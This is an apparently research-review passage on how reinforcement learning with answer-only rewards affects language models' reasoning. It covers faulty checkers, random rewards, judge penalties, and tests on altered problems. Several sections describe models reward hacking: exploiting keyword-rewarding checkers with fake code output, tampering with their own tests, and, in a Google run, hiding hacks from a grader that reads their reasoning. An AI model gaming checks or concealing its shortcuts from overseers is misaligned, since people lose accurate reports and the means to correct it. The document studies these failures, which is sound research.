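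The researchers then accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule pushed the models towards systematic overestimates or underestimates. If the right answer is 100 and the checker accepts 90 to 110, a model that makes small errors is rewarded most often when its answers centre on 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the model is rewarded most often when its answers centre on about 105.

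### Why two keywords had different effects

Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6 percent with a correct checker, 64.3 percent with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6 percent with the "python" fault. Both words earned a reward every time, so the value of the reward can't explain the difference between the two faults.

The models behaved differently depending on which word was rewarded. A model rewarded for "Certainly" mostly opened with the word and then worked through the sum as usual. A model rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like computer code, which no computer ran, and then made up its output. For the sum above, it gave -33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637.

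Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. They calculate each attempt's advantage using a correct checker, then take the average over the attempts that contain the keyword t:

C(t) = average of the true advantages of attempts containing t

In the following invented example, a model makes eight attempts and gets four right. With a correct checker, each right answer therefore has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has -1. Each keyword appears in four of the eight attempts.

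| | "Certainly" | "python" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the word | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Right answers without it | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conditional advantage | +0.5 | -0.5 |
| Faulty checker's average reward with the word | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty checker's average reward without it | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Attempts that contain either word earn more reward than attempts without it, so training makes each word more common. If the model started using "Certainly" every time and stayed as accurate as it is now when it uses the word, its accuracy would rise from 50 to 75 percent. With "python", accuracy would fall to 25 percent, but every attempt would earn the reward, so nothing would push accuracy back up.

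To test the idea more widely, the researchers trained OLMo with many different three-word phrases as the keyword. When a phrase was common at the start, accuracy tended to collapse if the phrase's conditional advantage was negative and to level off early if it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage also spread, because they appeared alongside correct work. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded, perhaps because the model learned to do the sums before it had used the phrases often enough for the extra reward to matter.

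These results show why a checker's overall error rate is a poor guide. The rate at the start depends on how often the model triggers the fault, and training can change how often that happens. If only 5 percent of attempts contain a keyword, the checker looks accurate, but if the keyword spreads to every attempt, the checker accepts every wrong answer. The error rate also doesn't reveal the difference between "Certainly" and "python", because it doesn't measure what else changes when the word becomes common.

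The keywords in this experiment also complicate Zhang's distinction between selecting old errors and learning new ones. The models could already write code-like text, and the reward made them do it far more often. An error that predates training can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether training makes it more common.

The researchers also tried to correct the training by using an accurate checker on some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten prevented most of the harm from the faults that had only stopped accuracy from rising. With "python", accuracy still collapsed unless every second step used the accurate checker. In most cases the rewarded habit survived even when accuracy recovered, because the models learned to combine it with correct working. An accurate answer check does not penalise a keyword or an invalid step of reasoning when the answer is right.

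### Rewards by coin toss

Some models improve even when the reward does not depend on the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and tested them on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 49.4 percent before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
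| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when they were rewarded by coin toss, for wrong answers, or for putting an answer in a box. They also often failed to benefit from training on a single problem, which Wang and colleagues had found greatly improved Qwen models.

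Shao and colleagues trace much of the Qwen gain to what they call code reasoning, which means writing Python code and predicting its output without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this on 65 percent of the problems. It got about 61 percent of those right, compared with 28 percent of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of problems on which it used code reasoning to over 90 percent.

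When the researchers made the untrained model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4 percent. This is better evidence that the habit helps than the fact that the two figures rose together. But the same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. A habit much like the one that ruined the models' decimal arithmetic helped Qwen2.5-Math on this test, so whether it helps must depend on the model and the task.

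### How a coin toss could help

When a coin toss decides the reward, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues suggest that the training signal comes from clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. This could favour habits that are already common, such as code reasoning in Qwen. Without clipping, their runs were unstable and showed no consistent gain.

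Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite in runs with the same model, where accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This calculation is less convincing than their runs. With random rewards, the ordinary part averages out to zero, so the smaller but consistent effect of clipping could still matter over many steps.

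The researchers' own explanation is that strong models benefit more. If n of G attempts are right, an accurate check gives the right ones a combined credit of n(G - n)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. Replacing the check with a coin toss removes all of this credit on average. For 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if half are right and 3 if 12 are right, so a model that is usually right loses less. This might explain why a strong model is disrupted less, but not why it improves, since on average no credit remains for right answers.

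A third explanation is that the models had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. The paper also found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on problems the models couldn't have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside Qwen models. It treats questions as leaked if the models got them wrong before training and right afterwards, so it may wrongly count questions the models had learned to solve.

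Chen and colleagues object that random rewards also improved a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's reasoning, but not the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have been trained on the test. The Qwen result suggests that training on the test isn't enough to produce the gain. The Llama result doesn't show that the gain could occur without such training, because the researchers say the models behind this Llama version had also been trained on MATH-500.

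On AIME 2025, which contains questions written after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed results by between -0.4 and 4.5 points. In a 2026 revision, they write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

The gain from wrong answers may also be less strange than it looks, because Shao and colleagues suggest that many of those answers were close to the right ones and came from largely sound reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang in which training only on a model's own wrong answers reduced scores on five mathematics tests by an average of 9.8 points. That doesn't contradict the gain of 24.1 points, which is measured against the untrained model. Shao and colleagues' model scored five points lower when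 trained on wrong answers than when trained on right ones.

Whatever the explanation, code reasoning spread under a reward that didn't favour it. A flawed method may likewise spread during training for reasons other than the right answers it produces, and a comparison run with random rewards would help to test this. Under the accurate reward, code reasoning became more common at first, then less common as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

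### Why the results differ

The weak tests in Zhang's study did little harm partly because a bug that passes one task's three tests will usually fail another task's. The model therefore had no general trick to learn like "Certainly" or "python", which worked on every problem.

A loophole also has to be easy to learn. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, a keyword that earned the reward only half the time didn't become dominant. They also describe a study in which models could tamper with their own tests. Only two of eight models learned to do so through rewards alone. Six models were first trained to imitate worked examples, only 1.2 percent of which contained tampering. Two of these, both Qwen models, were tampering within 100 training steps, and their real performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B, which is similar in size, hacked little or not at all.

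Model size may matter more for loopholes that are hard to find. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might detect what weak tests have in common across tasks. Small models can still exploit easy loopholes, as Egashira and colleagues' smaller model did with only 1.7 billion parameters.

Short runs can miss a loophole that a model would eventually find. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A 400-step run would have missed some of the six. Zhang's 800-step runs gave models more time to exploit loopholes, but they used the same 250 tasks, so there were no new loopholes to discover.

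## Experiments that also grade the reasoning

In the experiments with faulty checks, the reward ignored how the model reached its answer. Other researchers have kept the answer check and added a grade for the reasoning, much as examiners give marks for method as well as for the answer. They can compare this process reward with an answer-only reward to test whether flawed reasoning becomes rarer when it no longer earns full credit.

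### Two early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. One version wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate those with the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people. The two gave wrong answers at similar rates, 23.5 and 22.3 percent. People then checked the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each version for mistakes.

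At test time, each version again wrote 96 solutions. The researchers either took one with the most common answer or had a judge model choose one.

| Training | Flawed share of right answers, most common answer | Flawed share of right answers, judge's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.8% | 12.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions, then answers only | 12.1% | 3.7% |

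The first two rows seem to count against answer-only training, but in the third, where the model had first learned from people's solutions, answer-only training left the flawed share about the same. Differences of a percentage point mean little because the raters often disagreed. The 11.4 percent figure would be 4.8 percent if both raters had to object and 18.0 percent if one objection was enough. Nobody rated the first version's reasoning before its training, so its flawed share may already have been as high as the 19.8 percent measured afterwards.

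The judge in the last column was trained only on whether solutions reached the right answer, yet its verdicts agreed more closely with people's ratings of the steps than with the answer key. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a similar effect occurs in newer judges because checking the steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. But this works only if invalid steps lead to wrong answers. On problems where a rule like "attach a minus" gives the right answer, this training doesn't teach a judge to reject the rule.

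*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared judges on harder mathematics. Lightman and colleagues had people label 800,000 solution steps and used the labels to train a judge, which then chose among a model's solutions. It chose one with the right answer on 78 percent of the problems. On questions from recent exams, it scored 72.9 percent, and a judge trained on answers scored 63.8 percent. The researchers marked the chosen solutions by their answers alone, so these scores don't measure how many right answers had flawed reasoning. They also didn't use the judges to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the study doesn't test how a reward affects a model's methods.

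### A penalty for flawed right answers

Ding and colleagues did use a judge in training. Under their scheme, a right answer with sound reasoning earns 1, a flawed positive earns 0 and a wrong answer earns -1. To see what this does in GRPO, let s be the share of a group's rollouts that are right and sound, and w the share that are wrong. The average reward is then s - w, and a flawed positive differs from it by

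0 - (s - w) = w - s

A flawed positive therefore gains credit while wrong rollouts outnumber sound ones, and loses it once sound ones outnumber wrong ones. The table compares this reward with an answer-only reward of 1 or -1 on two invented problems. On the hard problem, one of the eight rollouts is sound, two are flawed positives and five are wrong. On the easier one, five are sound, two are flawed positives and one is wrong.

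| Reward compared with the group's average | Hard, answers only | Hard, with penalty | Easier, answers only | Easier, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +1.25 | +1.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Flawed positive | +1.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 | -0.5 |
| Wrong | -0.75 | -0.5 | -1.75 | -1.5 |

Flawed positives can help early in training because they supply many of the first successes. On the hard problem, only one rollout was sound, so a model that learned only from sound rollouts would have little to learn from. In a trial run, Ding and colleagues gave flawed positives the same reward of -1 as wrong answers from the start. Scores on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than with answer-only training, but ended up higher.

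The sign depends on the group, although Ding and colleagues describe its change as a shift from an early stage of training to a later one. A flawed positive on a hard problem can therefore still gain credit late in training. The scheme is most lenient on hard problems, where flawed positives are most common.

The penalty also helps on problems where a flawed method always gives the right answer. If all eight rollouts are correct, answer-only GRPO gives them equal rewards, so they provide no training signal. With the penalty, two flawed positives among the eight would score 0 and lower the average reward to 0.75. Because they score below average, training makes the flawed method less common.

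Ding and colleagues trained the judge that applies the penalty, a model with 4 billion parameters, to find the first mistake in a solution. A judge trained only to detect whether there was a mistake could often be right by guessing, so this one lost credit for placing the mistake far from its labelled position, even if it correctly classified the solution as flawed. On a separate test, it found 91 percent of flawed positives, and 87.5 percent of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Using it added less than 20 percent to the training time.

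Qwen2.5-32B averaged 54.8 on six tests when trained with the penalty, compared with 51.0 when trained on answers only. With the larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the judge, the measured share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5 to 7.1 percent on AIME 2024 and from 10.9 to 1.7 percent on AIME 2025. On the multiple-choice science test, it fell only from 45.7 to 42.0 percent.

Qwen3-32B isn't an independent check, because it also labelled the smaller judge's training examples. If both judges miss the same kinds of mistake, a model could learn to make those mistakes and appear to improve. People who checked 60 right answers from each model found flawed reasoning in 15 after answer-only training and in 9 after training with the penalty. This also suggests that the penalty helped, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The higher test scores are better evidence that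 the model learned more than how to satisfy the judge, because the tests score only the final answers.

### False alarms and pleasing the judge

A judge that flags solutions too readily penalises sound ones. Before its training, the 4-billion-parameter judge caught 98 percent of flawed positives, but about three in ten of its flags were wrong. Ding and colleagues got better results with the trained version. Their scheme also limits the harm from a false alarm, because a sound solution flagged by mistake gets a reward of 0, which is still more than a wrong answer gets.

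As with pupils' explanations, a larger share of flags are false alarms when flaws are rarer. Suppose a judge flags 91 percent of right answers reached by flawed reasoning and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound solutions. If training reduces the flawed share of right answers from 30 to 7 percent, the share of the judge's flags that are correct falls from 89 to 58 percent.

The choice of judge also matters. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as solvers and had models judge one another's answers. Judges that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families. The study tested judgments of answers, not of flawed reasoning behind right answers, but a judge could well overlook the kinds of invalid step it tends to write. Ding and colleagues' judge came from a later generation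 of Qwen than the models it graded, and Lu and colleagues count that generation as a separate family.

A model can also learn to exploit the judge. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of this for judges that score individual steps, because these judges learn from imperfect labels. Ding and colleagues saw it happen when they rewarded a model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first mistake. They meant the reward to discourage leaps in the reasoning, but it produced more of them, because the model began to skip the steps it wasn't confident about. Its scores rose at first and then stalled.

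A model's written reasoning can also leave out the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

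If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The penalty probably caused this rise, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. This was one small run that wasn't part of any production model, but Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

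The same could happen with a flawed method. A model penalised for writing "there are negatives, so attach a minus" might omit that step and go straight from 3 to -3. Ding and colleagues' judge offers some protection, because it is supposed to treat unexplained leaps as flaws, but it would not catch a model that gets its answer by the wrong rule and then writes a sound derivation to go with it.

### Giving the judge a mark scheme

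A rubric, or mark scheme, can make a judge more consistent by setting out what a good solution should contain. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics to grade reasoning during training, mainly to reduce "miracle steps", where a model jumps to the right answer without deriving it. The researchers link these jumps to recalled answers, because models could often give the answer when asked for it directly. They accept that some of the problems may have been easy, or their answers easy to guess.

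Rubrics are harder to produce than an answer key. The researchers needed Gemini-2.5-Pro, a large Google model, to write them, and then filtered them by hand. The method is therefore hard to use on problems that the strongest models can't solve. The researchers also can't fully separate the benefit of having a rubric from the benefit of learning from such a strong model. To do that, they would need to compare judges that learned from the same model, with and without rubrics.

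### Claims that a program can check

In some subjects, a program can check the reasoning without a judge model. Kim, Wang and colleagues did this with chess in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026). They first trained their models to imitate 10,000 analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis contained several possible moves, a prediction of how play would continue, an estimate of the chance of winning after each move, and a final choice. The fixed format let a program find each claim and check it against Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

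The researchers then trained one copy of each model with a reward for the quality of its move, and a second copy with that reward plus another for accurate claims.

| Model and training | Chose the best move | Average error in the claimed chance of winning | Chose the move its own analysis rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, then moves only | 53.4% | 45 points | 72% |
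| Qwen3-8B, then moves and claims | 53.6% | 22 points | 98% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 35 points | 98% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then moves only | 54.1% | 73 points | 31% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then moves and claims | 54.5% | 29 points | 99% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that reasoning can get worse under a reward that ignores it, because both copies of each model started from the same point and the measurements didn't depend on a judge model's opinion. The Llama model chose better moves while contradicting its own analysis more than two-thirds of the time, so it can't usually have been choosing moves by that analysis. As on many of Yu and colleagues' puzzle tasks, the written reasoning seems to have lost its connection with the answer. This damage is different from the spread of a wrong method that gives right answers.

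The improvement in the claims is less surprising, because they earned a reward. Predicting the continuation, which takes deep search, improved much less. The researchers also asked three AI judges to compare explanations from models that chose equally good moves. The judges rated the explanations from models trained on claims higher, by about 3.4 to 2.6 and 3.3 to 2.3 on a five-point scale. But the other models had skipped the imitation stage, so part of the difference may come from the tidy format.

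Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a much smaller model. Answer-only training raised the share of right answers from 44.6 to 76.0 percent, but the share of final answers that agreed with the reasoning fell from 82.1 to 62.1 percent. Rewarding the claims as well gave 76.3 percent right answers and 88.9 percent agreement. In the paper's results, answer-only training slightly improved the arithmetic in the steps, from 63.8 to 65.8 percent correct, although the abstract says it made the arithmetic worse. With the added reward, the arithmetic was 90.5 percent correct.

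A check on arithmetic wouldn't catch the wrong rule for subtracting negatives. In "8 minus 5 is 3; there are negatives, so attach a minus", the only calculation is correct, and the final answer agrees with the reasoning. The invalid step is the choice of sign, which a program could reject only if its designers had thought to check for it. An error catalogue has much the same limit, though checking claims by program does avoid the uncertainty of a judge model.

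### Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

Yu and colleagues tried to reconnect the reasoning and the answer. To the answer's score, which runs from 0 to 1, they added either the causal importance of the reasoning or its sufficiency:

reward = answer score + sufficiency

The researchers used the same form for causal importance. Adding either measure generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with answer-only training. Of the two, only sufficiency requires an outside model to read every rollout. They reduced the computation needed for causal importance by interrupting the reasoning at only ten points.

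A model could raise its sufficiency score just by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore also tested a stricter version that removes any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. Adding the scores together also risks ties, because a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns 0 + 1, the same as a right answer with insufficient reasoning. Ding and colleagues' scheme avoids such ties by always placing wrong answers last, though the ties didn't reduce accuracy in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

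Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, so these rewards would be more useful alongside a judge. A judge alone can't detect when sound working has nothing to do with the model's answer, and the rewards make it harder for a model to write such working.

The same researchers also tried a short supervised stage before RLVR, on eight tasks where both scores had ended close to zero. They trained the model to imitate the reasoning in solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini, but not the final answers, and then trained it with the ordinary answer-only reward.

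| Worked examples before RLVR | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Both scores kept rising during the answer-only stage, although the reward didn't depend on them. Accuracy ended at about 30 percent without examples and between 50 and 63 percent with larger numbers of examples. Uesato and colleagues' table suggests something similar, because answer-only training left reasoning mostly sound when the model had first learned from people's solutions. In both studies, training seems to have built on the reasoning the model already had. If so, giving a model a few dozen good examples beforehand may sometimes work as well as grading its reasoning throughout.

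### Proof checkers

Formal proof is a special case because the output the verifier checks is the reasoning itself. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a model writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics. Unless Lean has a fault, its checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A reward for passing the check is therefore both an outcome reward and a process reward.

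Grading each step can still help because it shows where a long proof went wrong, which a single mark of 0 doesn't. Kim and Yun (2026) used Lean to mark individual tactics and gave credit according to where the first error occurred. In most of their tests, this did better than rewarding only complete proofs. The gain comes from learning more from failed proofs, since none of the accepted proofs are flawed.

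Lean doesn't check the prose a model writes before its proof. A model could use the pupil's wrong rule to decide that (-8) - (-5) is -3, then give Lean a single command to do the arithmetic. Lean would accept the proof, and the reward would reinforce the wrong rule too. If the task were to prove the rule for all positive a and b, every attempt would fail, because the rule is false when a is smaller than b. So the choice of problem matters even with a perfect proof checker. Someone also has to translate the problem into Lean correctly, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would still pass.

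### Effects on accuracy

Better reasoning hasn't always brought more right answers.

| Study | What grades the reasoning | Right answers, answer-only training | Right answers, reasoning also graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | A trained judge model | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, chess (Qwen3-8B) | A program and a chess engine | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, word problems | A program | 76.0% | 76.3% |
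| Yu and colleagues, puzzle tasks | A measure of causal importance or sufficiency | Similar | Similar |
| Kim and Yun, formal proofs | Lean | Lower in most tests | Higher in most tests |

If the written reasoning has little effect on a model's answers, correcting it is unlikely to change them much. That may explain the results in chess, where the model trained only on moves chose well despite its contradictory analysis. In competition mathematics, models usually need their written steps, so an invalid step is more likely to lead to wrong answers on other problems. The studies differ in too many ways to test this explanation. Developers who care only about accuracy have little reason to pay for most of these schemes. The reason is much stronger if they want people to be able to check the working or learn from it.

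### Correcting the reward partway through

None of these experiments tested whether a model trained on answers alone keeps using flawed methods once its reasoning is also graded.

Ding and colleagues' penalty comes closest, because a flawed positive can earn credit on a problem early in training and be penalized on the same problem later. The flawed share fell as training went on, so any habits the early rewards had strengthened were not permanent. The researchers also varied the point at which the reward turns negative, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table's rewards for flawed positives are calculated from those points.

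| Reward for a flawed positive | When it starts to lose credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (answers only) | Never | 32.1 |
| 1/3 | Sound rollouts are twice as common as wrong ones | 34.6 |
| 0 | Sound rollouts are as common as wrong ones | 36.8 |
| -1/3 | Sound rollouts are half as common as wrong ones | 39.6 |

The model did better the earlier the correction began, as one would expect if rewarded flaws became harder to remove over time. But the models that switched earlier also faced a larger penalty throughout, which could explain the result by itself. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to introduce the same penalty at different points in training.

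Other attempts at correction have had mixed results. In Google's run, signs of hacking increased despite the penalty, but there was no similar run without the penalty, so we can't tell whether they would otherwise have increased even more. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the rewarded keyword usually remained when accuracy recovered, but the accurate check didn't penalise the keyword, so this isn't evidence that the habit was hard to correct.

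Yu and colleagues' worked examples would be a good way to test whether training on answers alone makes a model's reasoning harder to repair. They gave the examples before the answer-only reward, and 64 were enough to make a large difference. If the same 64 did much less for a copy of the model that had already trained on answers alone, that would be evidence that its reasoning had become harder to repair.

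## Tests on changed problems

Researchers can use transfer tests, which change the problem, to look for flawed methods in a trained model without grading its reasoning. Pupils who add up every number solve 3 + 4 = _ correctly but fail on 3 + 4 = _ + 5, and a similar change can expose a wrong method in a model.

In an early example from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still plays well but pursues something that coincided with the reward only in training. The reward had no loophole, but the training levels were non-discriminating items, because an agent could earn the reward on all of them by going right.

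### Trains with new names

Helff and colleagues took their train puzzles from SLR-Bench, a collection of logic problems, and renamed the trains to catch models that had listed individual trains instead of giving a general rule. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it labelled every train correctly in the original puzzle but failed in the renamed one. They checked the same answer on both versions, so a slip on a second attempt or a harder problem can't explain the failure.

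Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty.

| Model | Shortcuts: basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
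| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models classed as not trained with RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

(The counts for GPT-5-mini at high effort add up to 83, though the paper's text gives 84.)

The choice of check can change which model ranks higher. On the hard puzzles, checking only the labels would give GPT-5-nano about 77 percent and GPT-5 about 50 percent. When the trains are renamed, GPT-5-nano scores 3 percent and GPT-5 still scores 50 percent.

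More than 90 percent of the shortcuts were on medium and hard puzzles, and GPT-5-nano alone produced 368 of the 500. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use extra computing to find shortcuts as well as to reason better. As GPT-5-mini's effort increased from low to high, the share of hard puzzles it solved with a real rule rose from 8 to 44 percent, and the share it answered with a shortcut rose from 0 to 24 percent. The shortcuts therefore seem mainly to have replaced failed attempts rather than real rules.

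The eight models classed as not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts in 8,000 attempts. Three things weaken the contrast with RLVR-trained models. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained its models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which of them had RLVR. Only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid code, which left fewer chances for a shortcut to pass. And two of the three Olmo models, which did have RLVR, produced no shortcuts either.

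Olmo-3.1 32B, the Olmo model that took shortcuts, had the same training as Olmo-3 32B but with more RLVR. The researchers take this as a sign that models find shortcuts during longer training, which then reinforces them. Thirteen shortcuts in 1,000 attempts is not many, but these two models are much more alike than models from different companies.

The researchers' training comparison is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each, rewarding one with the label check and the other with the check that used renamed trains. In the copy trained on the label check, a gap between the label score and the renamed score opened at about step 250 and reached about 3.5 points, on a scale up to 10, by the end. The gap stayed near zero in the other copy.

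The runs differed only in the check, so this is direct evidence that an answer-only reward can make a flawed method spread. Unlike the bugs in Zhang's experiment, listing the trains works on every puzzle, which may be why only this shortcut spread.

The evidence comes from one pair of runs, one fairly small model and one kind of puzzle, and the researchers leave open whether other kinds of reasoning would show the same pattern. They also didn't test whether the habit is hard to correct.

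### A wrong rule or a harder problem

Most tests on changed problems require a model to make a new attempt, which it can fail for reasons other than a flawed method. The changed problem may be harder, or the model may have memorised the original answer. Wrong answers can help to distinguish between these explanations, as they do with pupils' bugs.

| What the model does | (-8) - (-5) | (-9) - (-2) | (-2) - (-9) |
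|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a sound method | -3 | -7 | 7 |
| Takes the gap and attaches a minus | -3 | -7 | -7 |
| Recites a memorised answer | -3 | -3 | -3 |
| Uses a sound method but sometimes slips | -3 | Usually -7, with varied errors | Usually 7, with varied errors |

The second problem detects a memorised answer but not a wrong rule. The third detects both, and the wrong answer given shows which of the two produced it. A researcher who recorded only whether the answer to the third problem was right would lose that information.

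In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a standard collection. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem. The original method still solved the simple version but not the hard one, which looked almost the same.

OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94 percent of the originals, 95 percent of the simple versions and 78 percent of the hard ones. Memorised answers can't explain much of that drop, because they would have been wrong for the simple versions too. But the hard versions also needed more advanced mathematics, so the drop doesn't measure how often the model misapplied an old method.

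Huang and colleagues read the incorrect solutions. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three people chosen at random sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible choices, 10 work, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the second has to sit next to both the first and the third. Now 20 of 720 ordered choices work, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 trials, and the researchers attributed 30 percent of its mistakes to this confusion.

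They also inspected 20 errors by each of two models on the hard versions, and attributed about 40 percent of o1-mini's and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to carrying over something from the original problem. With so few cases, the true figure for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent.

Another way to control for difficulty is to test models on the same changed problem with and without first showing them the old method. When Huang and colleagues showed models the original problem with its solution, the larger models solved many hard versions they had previously failed. But they also failed many they had previously solved, and most models gained less than five points overall. Some of the new failures would have happened by chance on any second attempt. The rest suggest that seeing the old method can mislead a model that can otherwise solve the problem.

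These models are now about two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The method for separating the causes is still useful.

### New numbers in old problems

Answer-only training might raise scores by teaching models the answers to well-known problems. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, tested for this by changing the numbers in problems from three American mathematics competitions, the 2023 AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training. Scores fell on the changed problems by an average of 48 to 73 percent, depending on the competition, and the researchers conclude that some training methods rely on superficial patterns.

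Their scoring accounts for much of the fall. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved every version, and most problems had five. If a model solves each version 80 percent of the time, independently, it solves all five only 33 percent of the time:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Its score would fall by more than half even if the new numbers were no harder for it than the old ones. Yao and colleagues also report the average score over all versions, which is fairer to compare with the score on the original problems.

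| Model and competition | Original numbers, before and after training | Changed numbers, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AMC 2023 | 33.4 → 92.3 | 27.4 → 85.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.8 → 51.7 | 7.9 → 50.9 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 3.5 → 37.3 | 2.8 → 32.2 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, AMC 2023 | 36.9 → 65.6 | 22.7 → 54.4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, AIME 2024 | 10.8 → 34.0 | 7.9 → 22.3 |
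| Oat-Zero-7B, AIME 2025 | 4.8 → 9.2 | 3.2 → 8.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement usually carried over to the changed problems. On the AMC, DAPO-Qwen-32B gained 58.9 points with the original numbers and 58.3 with the changed ones. The clearest exception is Oat-Zero-7B on AIME 2024, which gained 23.2 points with the original numbers and 14.4 with the changed ones. Each competition has only 30 or 40 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. But memorised answers can't account for most of these two models' gains.

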